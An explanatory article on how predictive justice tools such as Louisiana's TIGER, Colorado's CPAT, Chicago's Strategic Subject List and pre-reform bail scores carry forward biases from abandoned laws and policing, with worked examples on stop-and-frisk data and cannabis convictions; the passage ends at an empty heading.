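# How old training data brings discarded social biases back into predictive justice systems

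## What predictive justice systems learn from past records

Predictive justice systems are statistical or AI systems that police, judges, parole boards and lawyers use to forecast what a person will do or how a court will decide. Developers build them from records of past arrests, convictions, missed hearings and judgments. Some of those records date from a time when legislators, police or the public accepted a norm they have since abandoned. A model built on such records can keep reproducing that norm in its predictions. Legacy bias is the systematic error or unequal treatment that results.

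In the summer of 2024, Louisiana prison officials wrote to Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, to say that he could not have the parole hearing he was expecting in September. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges, and his disciplinary record was clean. But a scoring program called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, and a new law allows only prisoners with a low rating to go before the parole board, as ProPublica reported in 2025. TIGER mostly counts facts about the past that a prisoner cannot change: the offences, work history, age at first arrest, earlier parole revocations, and any marijuana-related convictions.

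A sociologist and a lawyer at Louisiana State University developed TIGER from 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people who had left the state's prisons. The corrections department has used it since 2018 (LSU, *Justice Reinvestment*, 2021). The original data therefore predate the state's marijuana reform, which took effect on 1 August 2021 (LegiScan, *LA HB652*, 2021). Before the reform, a first conviction for possessing 14 grams or less could bring 15 days in jail and a $300 fine, but afterwards the maximum penalty was a $100 fine (JURIST, *Louisiana governor signs bill eliminating jail time for possession of marijuana*, 2021).

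So a Louisiana prisoner's score may rest partly on what happened to people with marijuana convictions when the state still jailed people for small amounts. Nothing in the published account indicates that Alexander has such a conviction, and LSU describes the tool as under continuous validation and fine-tuning, so the department could have refitted it since. The score clearly affects parole. In May 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the parole board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

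### Kinds of system

TIGER is a risk score, a formula that weights facts about a person, adds them up, and turns the total into a number or a category. The weights usually come from regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact shifts the chance of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. The Georgia State Board of Pardons and Paroles publishes the weights for its own score. For men, each felony arrest before the current prison term adds 0.093, and each year of age on entering prison subtracts 0.049, so ten earlier felony arrests count about as much as being 19 years younger. Because this part of the score counts arrests rather than convictions, it depends on what the police did in those years as well as on what the man did.

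Other models predict the outcome of a case from text. Their developers collect past judgments, pair the facts of each case with its result, and train the model to find which wording goes with, say, the dismissal of a claim. Emory and Grossman (2026) warn in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* that such a tool may do well in the jurisdictions that supplied its cases and badly elsewhere, because precedent, procedural rules and judges' tendencies differ. The same reasoning applies to changes over time. If a court has overruled its own precedent, a tool trained on its earlier judgments may do badly on that point of law.

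General language models, the technology behind chatbots, are predictive justice systems only in a looser sense, since nobody trains them specifically to forecast verdicts. They generate the most probable words given a prompt and the text they learned from. Lawyers use them to draft contract clauses, search case law and sort documents for disclosure. The models can pick up old norms from any older text in the training set, and they have no short list of weights that a lawyer could check for those norms.

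### How old records become a points table

Risk scores are the easiest of these systems to analyze. Colorado's pretrial tool, the CPAT, dates from 2012, and its makers published both the method and the point values. Pretrial staff use it when a judge sets the conditions of a defendant's release before trial. In slides on a revised version, Adams County (2024) lists the parts of such a tool: risk factors, scores for those factors, and cut-points that divide the total into categories.

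Stanford Law School (2019) describes how a pretrial risk assessment tool was built. Staff in ten counties interviewed and collected data on 2,000 people booked into jail over 16 months. About a third of them stayed in jail until their cases closed, so they had no chance to miss a hearing or commit an offence outside. The researchers excluded them and used the 1,315 people whom the courts had released. The release decisions of that period therefore determined who could be in the sample. From more than 100 recorded factors, the researchers picked 29 that correlated with missed hearings or new offences, then used regression to reduce these to 12.

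The Colorado team kept a factor if chance alone would produce so strong a link to failure less than 30% of the time. This was looser than the 5% limit researchers commonly use, which would have left too few factors with so small a sample. The team then gave each remaining factor one point per percentage point of added risk. If people who had once served a jail sentence failed 4 percentage points more often than people who had not, a past jail sentence was worth 4 points.

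The full table appears in the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) Administration, Scoring, and Reporting Manual* (2013):

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| No home or cell phone | 5 |
| Does not own the home | 4 |
| Does not contribute to rent or mortgage | 9 |
| Past or current problem with alcohol | 4 |
| Past or current mental health treatment | 4 |
| Age at first arrest: 19 or younger / 20–24 / 25–34 / 35 or older | 15 / 12 / 10 / 0 |
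| Past jail sentence | 4 |
| Past prison sentence | 10 |
| Active warrant | 5 |
| Another case pending | 13 |
| Currently under supervision | 5 |
| Bond or supervision once revoked | 4 |

The total runs from 0 to 82. Scores up to 17 fall in category 1, 18 to 37 in category 2, 38 to 50 in category 3, and anything higher in category 4.

A man of 40 who has a phone, rents his flat, pays the rent himself and has never been in trouble before scores 4 points, which puts him in category 1. If police had arrested him once, at 18, and he had spent a week in jail for it, he would get another 15 points for the early arrest and 4 for the jail sentence. His total would be 23, which would put him in category 2. Neither item depends on what the offence was or whether it is still an offence. Under the manual, staff also do not count a citation or summons as an arrest. If police in his town later began giving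 teenagers citations for that offence instead of arresting them, a younger man who did the same thing would score 4.

Staff then report the score to the judge in standard wording. For the man with 23 points, they would say that his score is "consistent with other Colorado defendants" of whom, on average, 80% had no new case filed against them and 85% came to court. The agency may then draw on the interview and other documents as well as the score to recommend release conditions that it thinks will manage the risk, or it may state that no conditions would be enough. Under the manual, the score cannot determine whether a defendant gets cash bail or release on a promise to return, and the judge may disagree with both the score and the recommendation. A Louisiana prisoner with a moderate rating gets no such second stage of review.

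Researchers re-examined Colorado's table between January 2018 and June 2020 and built a revised version, which the National Institute of Corrections' *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study Final Report* (2020) covers. In May 2019, 22 counties were still using the original.

### Labels, predictors and two measures of quality

A model's label is the outcome it is trained to predict. The CPAT's label is "any failure", which treats missing a court date and having a new criminal case filed as the same outcome. A predictor is an input the model uses to make its forecast, such as age at first arrest.

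A proxy stands in for something that nobody measured. Rearrest is the usual proxy for reoffending, since no database records the crimes that police never learned of. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to another common proxy, the use of missed hearings to measure flight. People miss court because of work, transport or confusion about schedules, and few are fleeing. Predictors can be proxies as well. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that police there arrested Black men all the time over trivial things, so three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, while the same record suggested serious trouble for a white man. A formula that adds the same points for each arrest treats the two records as equal.

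A tool is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed rates. If it predicts a 30% chance of rearrest for each of 200 people and police rearrest 60 of them, it is well calibrated for that group. If police rearrest only 30, the predicted risk was twice the observed rate.

AUC measures how well a score ranks people, as the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people with scores of 50 and 30 were rearrested, and three with scores of 40, 20 and 10 were not. Pairing each person who was rearrested with each person who was not gives six pairs. The rearrested person has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk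 Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN, the tool used in US federal prisons.

A tool can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. If one tool gives everyone twice the probability that another does, both rank people in the same order and so have the same AUC, but at most one of them can be well calibrated. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that an old model's probabilities are still right. Accuracy is no better a guide. LSU credits TIGER with at least 80% accuracy and the 13-question form it replaced with 62%. But 42% to 47% of Louisiana parolees return to prison within five years, so predicting that none of them will return would be right more than half the time.

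### What makes a bias a legacy bias

A model has legacy bias only if its training data predate a changeover date (the date on which a law, practice or norm changed), the old norm affected what went into the records, and somebody uses the model after the change. The model learns P_old(Y|X), the probability of the label Y given the predictors X under the old norm, but its users apply it where P_new(Y|X) holds.

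Suppose, for illustration, that under the old law police rearrested 40 of every 100 released people with one earlier marijuana conviction, and that 15 of those 40 arrests were for possession alone. Then police stop making arrests for possession. If nothing else changes, the rearrest rate falls to 25 in 100, but a model trained on the old records still predicts 40. If police had made most of the possession arrests in Black neighbourhoods, the model will also overstate the risk of rearrest more for Black people than for white people with the same record.

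Fresh labels would correct the 40, but the old conviction would stay in each person's file and continue to serve as a predictor. Bao and colleagues ask whether convictions for acts since decriminalised should count towards a person's total at all. They point out that several models can be about equally accurate, so leaving out such convictions need not reduce accuracy much. The effect on accuracy would have to be measured in each state.

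TIGER plausibly meets all three conditions for marijuana, although the doubt about refitting remains. No one has measured how far the old penalties shifted anyone's score.

"The norm changed" can mean that values, law or circumstances changed. Values change when people revise their views of what is wrong. During Louisiana's reform, Governor John Bel Edwards said in a statement reprinted in NORML's *Louisiana* (2021) that he believed "deeply" that the state should no longer incarcerate people for minor infractions. Law changes through the repeal or overruling of a rule, as when Louisiana ended jail for 14 grams or less. Changed circumstances alter conduct or its results without anyone revising a moral or legal view, as when courts start sending text-message reminders and fewer people miss their hearings, or when crime falls for reasons nobody fully understands.

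The evidence for the three is not equally good. A change of law has a date and a text, but a change of values seldom has either, and a new statute is a poor proxy for one. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB NO. 652* (2021) records that a House committee restored the marijuana bill's existing penalties for first convictions before the full House removed jail time. The Senate then passed the bill by 20 votes to 17. Values in the state were plainly divided in 2021, even though the law changed on 1 August. Norms can also reverse, so a changeover date does not necessarily mark an improvement. Louisiana widened parole eligibility in 2017 and abolished parole for nearly all new prisoners in 2024. ProPublica found that the parole board freed 185 people in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office, compared with 858 in the two years before.

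Historical bias is a broader concept than legacy bias, because the norm behind it may still be in force. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia whom ProPublica interviewed about TIGER, said that Black people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate as white people but that police arrest them more because their neighbourhoods are more heavily policed. Where that is still so, there is no changeover date after which the records are free of this bias. This year's records have the same slant as those from twenty years ago, and a model retrained on them will be just as unfair.

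Temporal drift is also broader than legacy bias. Emory and Grossman use the term for any change over time that makes a model less reliable. They separate data drift, in which the incoming cases change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Neither has to involve an abandoned norm or disadvantage any group. For example, if reminders cut missed hearings by the same proportion for everyone, an old bail score will have no legacy bias from this change, but it will overstate everyone's risk by the same proportion and should be recalibrated.

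Reforms rarely happen one at a time. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson counted changes to pretrial justice in all fifty US states within five years, and a county that gives up cash bail may well start sending court reminders in the same month. If fewer people then miss court than the old score predicted, the difference alone does not show which change made the score wrong.

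## Arrests and convictions recorded under abandoned laws and policing

Criminal records bring old laws and policing into a risk score through both the outcome the model is trained to predict (the label) and the predictors it uses. If developers train a model to predict "any rearrest", they count every arrest police made in the years the data covers, including arrests for things that have since become legal and arrests by patrols that a court later found unlawful. The predictors can include convictions for offences the legislature has since repealed, because these often stay in a person's file. A score that adds up earlier convictions still counts them, even if developers have retrained the model on this year's arrests.

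### Arrests that police no longer make

In an invented example, police rearrest 10% of released people in each of two groups, A and B, for a violent offence within a year. Under the old law, they also make arrests for drug possession. Because police patrol group A's streets more heavily, these arrests add 15 percentage points to the rearrest rate in group A and only 5 in group B. Nobody in the example is rearrested for both kinds of offence, so a model that fits these data well will predict rearrest rates of 25% for group A and 15% for group B.

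Then the legislature decriminalises possession and those arrests stop. Violent rearrests continue at the same rate, so 10% is now the right prediction for everyone, but the old model does not change its predictions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent rearrest, before and after | 10% | 10% |
| Possession rearrest, before | 15% | 5% |
| Old model's prediction | 25% | 15% |
| True rate of any rearrest, after | 10% | 10% |
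| Prediction divided by true rate | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A judge who releases everyone with a predicted risk below 20% would release all of group B and none of group A, although the two groups are equally risky. Scaling every prediction down by the same factor does not solve this. If the groups are the same size, the average prediction is 20% and the average true rate is 10%, so halving every prediction makes the model right on average. But it still predicts a higher risk for A (12.5%) than for B (7.5%).

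The old model was statistically accurate when it was new, because police rearrested 25% of group A. But a judge who read that figure as the chance of a violent offence would have been wrong even then. A model trained only on violent rearrests would have predicted 10% for both groups throughout.

Deleting group identity from a model's inputs removes the gap between groups only if nothing else in the data reveals the group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have recorded rates of 25% and 15%, and that 80% of group A live in the north of the city and 80% of group B in the south. A model given only the district predicts the average for each, which is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 15% = 23% in the north and 17% in the south. The average prediction is then 21.8% for people in group A and 18.2% for people in group B, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.6. If a share *p* of each group lives in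 its own district, the gap is 10 × (2*p* − 1)² points. It is 8.1 points when *p* is 95% and zero only when both groups are spread evenly across the two districts.

Even this calculation overstates how much the repair helps, because it assumes that police chose whom to arrest by group. If they instead arrested more of whoever was on the street in the north, the extra arrests would be tied to the district, and the model would learn them in full whether or not its data included anyone's group. A developer could delete the district too, but the number of earlier arrests would remain among the predictors, and the same patrols produced those arrests.

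The effect of abandoned laws and policing on a model depends on how much of its actual label consists of kinds of arrests that police no longer make. The effect can be small. When researchers applied a model trained on one generation to people born later, leaving out drug arrests barely changed the errors they found.

### Police forecasts and discredited policing

Police departments also use systems that predict where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined whether such systems had learned from policing that investigators or courts later condemned. It defines "dirty data" as records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices, such as planted evidence, manipulated crime statistics and racially skewed arrests.

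"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" identifies thirteen American jurisdictions where a forecasting system overlapped in time with documented police misconduct. A comparison of dates showed that in nine of them, records from the years of misconduct were available to train or inform the system. The evidence was unclear in the other four (Baltimore, Ferguson, Maricopa County and Milwaukee).

The availability of tainted records does not show that a predictive system used them, and the evidence in some of the nine cases is thin. For Newark, the researchers could say only that a pilot might have drawn on the tainted records. In Suffolk County, New York, they could not identify the vendor. The type of police misconduct also matters. In Miami, the Justice Department found excessive use of firearms, and it is not obvious how that would distort a map of past burglaries. Unlawful stops and arrests are a more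 direct problem because they become entries in the data.

Chicago is the best-documented case. From 2012 its police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The score used earlier arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, as well as age at the latest arrest and gang affiliation. The ACLU of Illinois found that a significant number of the department's stops in 2012 and 2013 were unlawful and that these fell disproportionately on Black residents. A federal investigation of records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional force and poor record-keeping. So the list used arrests by a department that was breaking the law at the time. The data made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56% of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score.

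Nobody has shown how different those scores would have been if the police had acted lawfully. More than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. Bad arrest records cannot have raised their scores directly.

The list also led to new police records. Richardson and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation study of an early version, which found no reduction in gun violence. But in the year after the police began using the list, people on it were 39% more likely than similar people who were not on it to have a recorded contact with the police. A later model trained on those contacts would partly reflect whom the earlier model had selected.

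The researchers had to infer more about New Orleans and Maricopa County. The Justice Department found that from 2005 to 2011 New Orleans police made unlawful stops and arrests and failed to investigate violence against women, so their records from those years probably contain too many offences of some kinds and too few of others. Between 2012 and 2018 the city used a system from the data company Palantir, which worked with the police department's data. Outsiders could not inspect the system, and the researchers could conclude only that it very probably included some of the 2005 to 2011 records. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found that the sheriff's office had made racially biased stops. Police in Mesa share data with that office and use forecasts from the company PredPol, but it is unknown whether the sheriff's records affected those forecasts.

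PredPol defended its system by saying that it uses only the type, place and time of reported crimes, and leaves out drug offences and traffic citations because officers have so much discretion over them. This removes possession arrests from the label. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion in recording other crimes. Los Angeles police, for example, misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, although there is no evidence that the wrong entries reached PredPol. The reply is fair, but misrecording is a different problem from arrests made under a repealed law, and it does not necessarily favour any group.

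The study's most useful finding for legacy bias is that none of the settlements in these jurisdictions restricted the use of data that police had already gathered. The settlements typically prohibited the bad practices, and most of the jurisdictions changed how they collected data.

### New York's stop-and-frisk records

New York has the most thoroughly examined records of this kind. Under "stop, question and frisk", officers briefly detained people they suspected of a crime and often patted them down for weapons. The change in policing dates from 12 August 2013, when Judge Shira Scheindlin of the Southern District of New York held the city liable for unreasonable stops and racial discrimination in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013).

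Police had made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88% of them led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers frisked 2.3 million people and found a weapon on 1.5% of them. The uncontested figures by race were:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of city residents, 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Stops in which the officer recorded using force | 23% | 24% | 17% |
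| Stops that yielded a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops that yielded other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

What a model learns from these records depends heavily on the outcome it is trained to predict. A model trained to predict who gets stopped learns that Black New Yorkers are at high risk. They were at high risk of being stopped, but that is weak evidence about who commits crimes. If the model instead predicts whether officers find a weapon, it rates the white people in the data as slightly riskier. A likely reason is that officers needed less suspicion to stop a Black or Hispanic person, so a larger share of those stops found no weapon.

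A developer cannot just delete the unlawful stops, because nobody knows which they are. The plaintiffs' expert analyzed the forms officers filled in after stops, and the court relied on that analysis to find that at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion. The judge thought the true number was probably far higher. Officers did not file a form for every stop, and the form let them tick boxes instead of explaining why they made the stop. They ticked "furtive movements" on about 42% of forms and "high crime area" on about 55%, and the expert did not class a stop as unjustified if those were the only two boxes ticked. By 2009, officers named no specific suspected crime on 36% of forms, up from 1% in 2004.

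The city later agreed to drop its appeal and begin the reforms the court had ordered, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which brought the case. A police spokesperson told the Amsterdam News (2026) that reported stops had fallen from over 680,000 in 2011 to fewer than 30,000 in 2025. A model that treated the 2011 figure as normal would now greatly overestimate how often police stop people.

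Some NYPD stops are still unlawful, though. The NYPD Monitor's *Monitors 2025 End of Year Report* (2026) put the share at 11% in the first half of 2025, while the officers' own supervisors had found only 1% of the same stops unlawful. The 11% is not comparable with the figure of under 5% in *Floyd* (200,000 of 4.4 million stops), which was a minimum based on tick boxes, whereas the monitor audited stops individually. The higher rate therefore does not show that policing has got worse. According to the Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*, 83% of stops by specialised patrol teams were legal by the end of 2025, against 94% for regular officers, and about 91% of the people the teams stopped, frisked and searched were Black or Hispanic. Data from after 2013 therefore have less of a problem with the volume of stops than with their racial make-up,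 and only the volume problem is clearly a legacy of earlier policing.

The influence of the stop forms on working systems is also easy to overstate. Richardson and colleagues include New York because a 2015 pilot of the forecasting product HunchLab used the department's historical crime data, but HunchLab's maker said that it would not use data about people, such as arrests. Researchers have made more use of the stop forms. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, lists five studies that drew on them.

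### Unfairness that survives correction

A common way to correct for known bias in the data is to set a separate cut-off for each group, so that the model wrongly flags the same share of innocent people in all of them. Researchers call this "equal opportunity". *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that this correction can fail if prejudiced decisions determined who got into the data. Under the conditions set out in the paper, the corrected model still disadvantages the group that those decisions harmed.

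In a hypothetical city, every innocent resident has a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the scores are spread evenly among both Black and white residents. Police stop Black people at any score, but white people only at 6 or above. A developer then chooses cut-offs that flag the most suspicious 20% of innocent people in each group's stop records. White people in the records have scores from 6 to 10, so the top 20% are those with a 10. Black people in the records have scores from 1 to 10, so the top 20% are those with a 9 or 10. Although the rule flags the same share of innocent people in each group's records, it flags 10% of innocent white people and 20% of innocent Black people across the whole city.

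The innocent white people in the records looked unusually suspicious, since police would otherwise have left them alone. A cut-off that seems strict for them is therefore lenient for white residents in general. Let *Z* = 1 mean that police stopped the person, and *Z* = 0 that they did not. The correction equalises P(flagged | innocent, group, *Z* = 1) across groups, but the records omit everyone with *Z* = 0, including many people whom police might stop next.

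Kallus and Zhou tested this on the New York forms. They trained a model to predict whether searching someone suspected of carrying a weapon would find nothing, and set the cut-offs so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the data. When they reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct, the rate among innocent people stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. A stricter correction, which also equalised the share of weapon carriers the model missed, narrowed the gaps, but the model still wrongly targeted 15% of innocent white people and 22% of innocent white Hispanic people.

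These estimates rest on a strong assumption. The forms cover only people the police stopped, so the reweighting treats them as typical of everyone of the same race in the same precinct. If officers picked out people who behaved oddly, that assumption is false, and the true gaps could be larger or smaller. The proof does not depend on New York, however, and it applies to other records filtered in the same way, such as bail data that cover only the defendants whom judges released.

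The problem would largely disappear if police used the model only to veto stops that officers already wanted to make, and if officers still chose people the same way as when the training data was recorded. The model would then be applied to the same kind of people it was trained on. However, reported stops in New York have fallen by more than 95%, so the people officers stop today are unlikely to resemble those stopped in 2011.

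### Where the predictors came from

The second route is through the facts that a score counts about a person. Scoring prisoners on their past is about a century old, and its early history shows how far the choice of predictors can depend on the views of the time. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), Megan Stevenson and Robynn Cox argue that the first tools grew out of the belief that inborn defects cause most crime and that the state should confine the "defective" indefinitely.

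Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, developed the first score that a parole system adopted. His 1928 study of Illinois parolees used 21 equally weighted factors, including criminal record, work history, nationality or race, "mental age", psychiatric personality type, and "social type", which had categories such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Illinois introduced the score in 1933, and no other state used such a tool until the 1960s. Nearly all the facts in it dated from around the time of sentencing, so a prisoner could do little to improve his score, a complaint that also applies to TIGER.

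Clark Tibbitts, who had worked on Burgess's study, built a version for one Illinois prison that gave "white marks" for good signs and "black marks" for bad ones. Being Black earned a black mark, and so did returning to a Black neighbourhood.

A since-abandoned norm about homosexuality entered at least one prediction tool in the same way. In a 1935 dissertation on 1,000 boys from a private institution, Courtlandt van Vechten built an instrument in which "serious homosexuality" counted towards failure on parole, while "mild" homosexuality predicted success. The correlation may have been real in his data. Parole officers of the 1930s could well have treated a boy's homosexuality as a failure in itself, in which case the norm affected both the predictor and the outcome it was used to predict. That explanation is a guess, and there is no sign that any parole board used his instrument.

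The evidence for a link to eugenics is mixed. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his 1924 textbook endorsed a leading eugenicist. But he mostly studied the social causes of crime, and historians have often counted the Chicago sociologists among the opponents of eugenics. Stevenson and Cox answer that reformers of the period saw no conflict between social and hereditary explanations. They concede that the early authors rarely stated a eugenic purpose, so their argument relies on the language of the studies, the authors' other commitments and how Illinois used the scores.

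Modern risk scores resemble Burgess's in the kinds of facts that developers think worth collecting. Colorado's pretrial table, for example, still gives points for mental health treatment and for not owning a home. Those points may be statistically justified, but developers could only test factors that somebody had chosen to record. The resemblance does not show that any modern score has inherited a number from Burgess. Developers now estimate their weights from recent data, and the tools no longer use race explicitly, though many of the inputs correlate with it. Stevenson and Cox themselves reject the idea that a practice is automatically wrong because its origins are tainted.

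### Cannabis convictions that still count

Cannabis records are a clear current example of a predictor that outlasts the law behind it. Powell, Lageson and colleagues report in *The Intersection of Cannabis Legalization, Criminal Record Relief, and Emerging Adulthood* that 24 US states and the District of Columbia had legalised recreational use for adults by March 2025. Convictions from before legalisation are unevenly spread by race. In a recent survey, 24.5% of Black adults and 23.1% of white adults said they had used cannabis in the past year, but a 2020 American Civil Liberties Union study found that Black people were on average 3.64 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possessing it.

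The best measurement of how these convictions affect a score comes from the federal courts. Federal sentencing guidelines convert a defendant's earlier sentences into criminal history points, which determine a category. A higher category brings a longer recommended sentence. Unlike TIGER, the score comes from fixed rules rather than a fitted model, but the commission that writes the guidelines tests how well it predicts rearrest.

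The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Weighing the Impact of Simple Possession of Marijuana* reports that in fiscal year 2021, 4,405 people, or 8% of all federal offenders, received criminal history points for earlier sentences for possessing marijuana. Those points moved 1,765 of them into a higher criminal history category. About one in ten of the 4,405 had no other criminal history points. Of the earlier sentences, 79% were for less than 60 days in prison or involved no custody.

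Over the same period, federal courts almost stopped sentencing people for marijuana possession. Reason's *Pot Possession Cases Have Plummeted in Federal Courts* reported that the number sentenced fell from 2,172 in fiscal year 2014 to 145 in 2021. Federal sentencing guidelines nevertheless continued to add punishment for past possession.

The figure of 1,765 is better read as an upper limit on the number of cases in 2021 that reflect legacy bias in the strict sense. Possession was still a federal crime that year, and some of the earlier convictions will have come from states where it was also still a crime.

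There appears to be no comparable count for state risk scores. Neither TIGER nor Colorado's table excludes cannabis cases, and Chicago's list counted narcotics arrests. PredPol excluded drug offences, but it forecasts where crime will happen, so the exclusion does not help a person with a conviction from 2005.

### What clearing a record changes

Many states that legalised cannabis also passed laws to seal or expunge old records. Some of these laws are automatic, so the state starts the process without an application, and sometimes software clears the records in bulk. A law may cover arrests, convictions or both.

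Whether a state clears arrests as well as convictions can decide a person's category. Suppose the 40-year-old man in Colorado, whose only trouble with the law was one arrest at 18 and a week in jail, had been arrested for possession. If the state clears everything and pretrial staff stop counting it, he drops from 23 points to 4 and from category 2 to category 1. If the state clears the conviction and jail sentence but leaves the arrest, he loses only the 4 points for jail and stays in category 2 with 19 points.

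Clearance also has to reach every copy of the record. Police departments, court administrators and other agencies keep separate files. According to Powell and colleagues, the obstacles include errors in the data and private background-check companies that ignore expungements. Some people never learn that the state has cleared their record. It is hard to say how many eligible records remain, and Powell and colleagues write that little is understood about whether the new laws can bring quick relief on a meaningful scale.

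Even clearing every cannabis conviction would not change the weights of a model already trained on those records. Suppose a developer estimated the weight for "any earlier conviction" when a third of those convictions were for cannabis. If a man's record is cleared, the weight no longer applies to him, but it still applies to a woman with an old shoplifting conviction, even though it partly reflects how often police used to rearrest cannabis users.

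### Whether an old conviction still predicts

The main argument for counting these convictions is that they may still help predict reoffending. A man who broke a law in 2005 knew it was the law, even if the legislature has since repealed or changed it, and people who break one rule may be more likely to break others. Criminal history as a whole does predict rearrest. In studies by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, police rearrested 27% of federal offenders with no criminal history points, 42% of those with one point and 81% of those with 13 or more.

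These figures combine all offences, however, so they do not show that a cannabis conviction predicts as well as a burglary conviction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has tested a different part of the score, the "status points" given to people who committed their offence while already serving a sentence such as probation. It found that these points applied in 38% of cases over five years and moved 62% of the people concerned into a higher category. Without them, the score's success in predicting rearrest fell only from 65.1% to 64.9%. An item can evidently lengthen many recommended sentences while adding almost nothing to the forecast. Researchers could test cannabis points the same way, by removing them and checking the predictions again. Until someone does, how much they add to the score's accuracy remains untested.

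If the convictions did predict rearrest, there could be three reasons. People with convictions might be more willing to offend. They might live where police make many arrests, in which case the predictor and the label share the same bias. The record might also make life harder, since employers and landlords check it, and someone without work or a stable home may be more likely to end up back in court. Including the conviction would make the model more accurate in all three cases, but only in the first would it reveal something about the person's own disposition.

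A validation study can measure how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the conviction, but that measurement doesn't settle whether the state should count it. The only difference between two people who smoked the same amount of cannabis in 2005 may be that police caught one of them, and at the arrest rates above, that person was much more likely to be Black. A legislature that has decided nobody should go to jail for possession can consistently decide that nobody should stay in jail longer because of it, even if predictions become somewhat less accurate. It could also decide the opposite, on the ground that it is fair to hold it against someone that they broke the law of the day.

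## Bail risk scores built before bail reform

A bail score can go out of date even if no law is repealed and police arrest the same people as before. In 2018 Koepke and Robinson argued that bail reforms had left American courts with scores that overstate risk. They called these forecasts "zombie predictions" because they revive outcomes from a bail system that has since changed. Under that system, judges commonly set a sum of money, and defendants who could not pay waited for trial in jail.

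### How a reform makes an old score too high

Under bail reform, courts remind defendants of their court dates, officers supervise people after release, and judges set less cash bail, so fewer defendants sit in jail long enough to lose a job or a home. If these measures work, defendants now miss court less often and commit fewer offences than people with similar records did before the reforms. Developers who collected their data before the reforms could not measure that effect, so their tools keep predicting the old rates.

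Koepke and Robinson report that Virginia's tool used data from 1998 and 1999, Ohio's used data from 2006 and 2007, and Florida's used data from 2011. COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in several states use, relied on data from 2004 and 2005. Data cannot reflect reforms made after it was collected, though its age alone does not make a tool wrong.

The overstated risk matters most where a court uses a fixed table to turn scores into recommendations. Suppose a table recommends detention for anyone with a predicted 30% or higher chance of missing court, and reminders then cut everyone's chance by a quarter. A woman with an old prediction of 36% now has a true risk of 27%, but the table still recommends detention. More generally, if a reform cuts risk by a share *r* and the table's threshold is *t*, the table is now too harsh on everyone whose old prediction is between *t* and *t*/(1 − *r*),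 which in this example is between 30% and 40%.

If the judge follows the recommendation, the woman stays in jail and cannot show that she would have come to court. Her case then adds no data that could correct the score.

### From a score to a recommendation

Real tables usually combine the score with the charge. NACDL's *The Colorado Bail Book* (2015), a guide for defence lawyers, reprints a sample table that a state commission drew up in 2012. The table has a row for each of the four risk categories of Colorado's pretrial tool, the CPAT, and columns for charges from the most serious felonies to traffic offences. Each cell holds one of four responses: detention after a hearing, intense supervision, basic or enhanced supervision, or release with no conditions. The commission expected counties to adapt the table to local needs.

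Mauro and Erler (2018), who ran the pretrial programmes in Denver and Weld County, describe the practice there in *Presentation to the Bail Blue Ribbon Commission*. Denver adopted the CPAT in 2012, together with a system that matched supervision to risk, and updated its table in 2016. Of the supervision orders Denver courts made in 2017, 9% required no supervision and 80% required an enhanced level or stricter. An inflated score could therefore easily lead to extra conditions even when it did not lead to jail.

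Koepke and Robinson also object that these tables contain moral judgments the public rarely gets to examine. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, somebody has to decide whether a 30% chance of a missed hearing justifies locking a person up, and statistics cannot settle that.

Judges can also ignore the table. Kentucky has required them to consider a risk score since 2011. A study by Megan Stevenson, as described by The Intercept, found that releases without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. A 2019 study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. A score that overstates risk therefore does less harm where judges give it little weight, though their own decisions may be no fairer.

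### Whether the reforms lower risk

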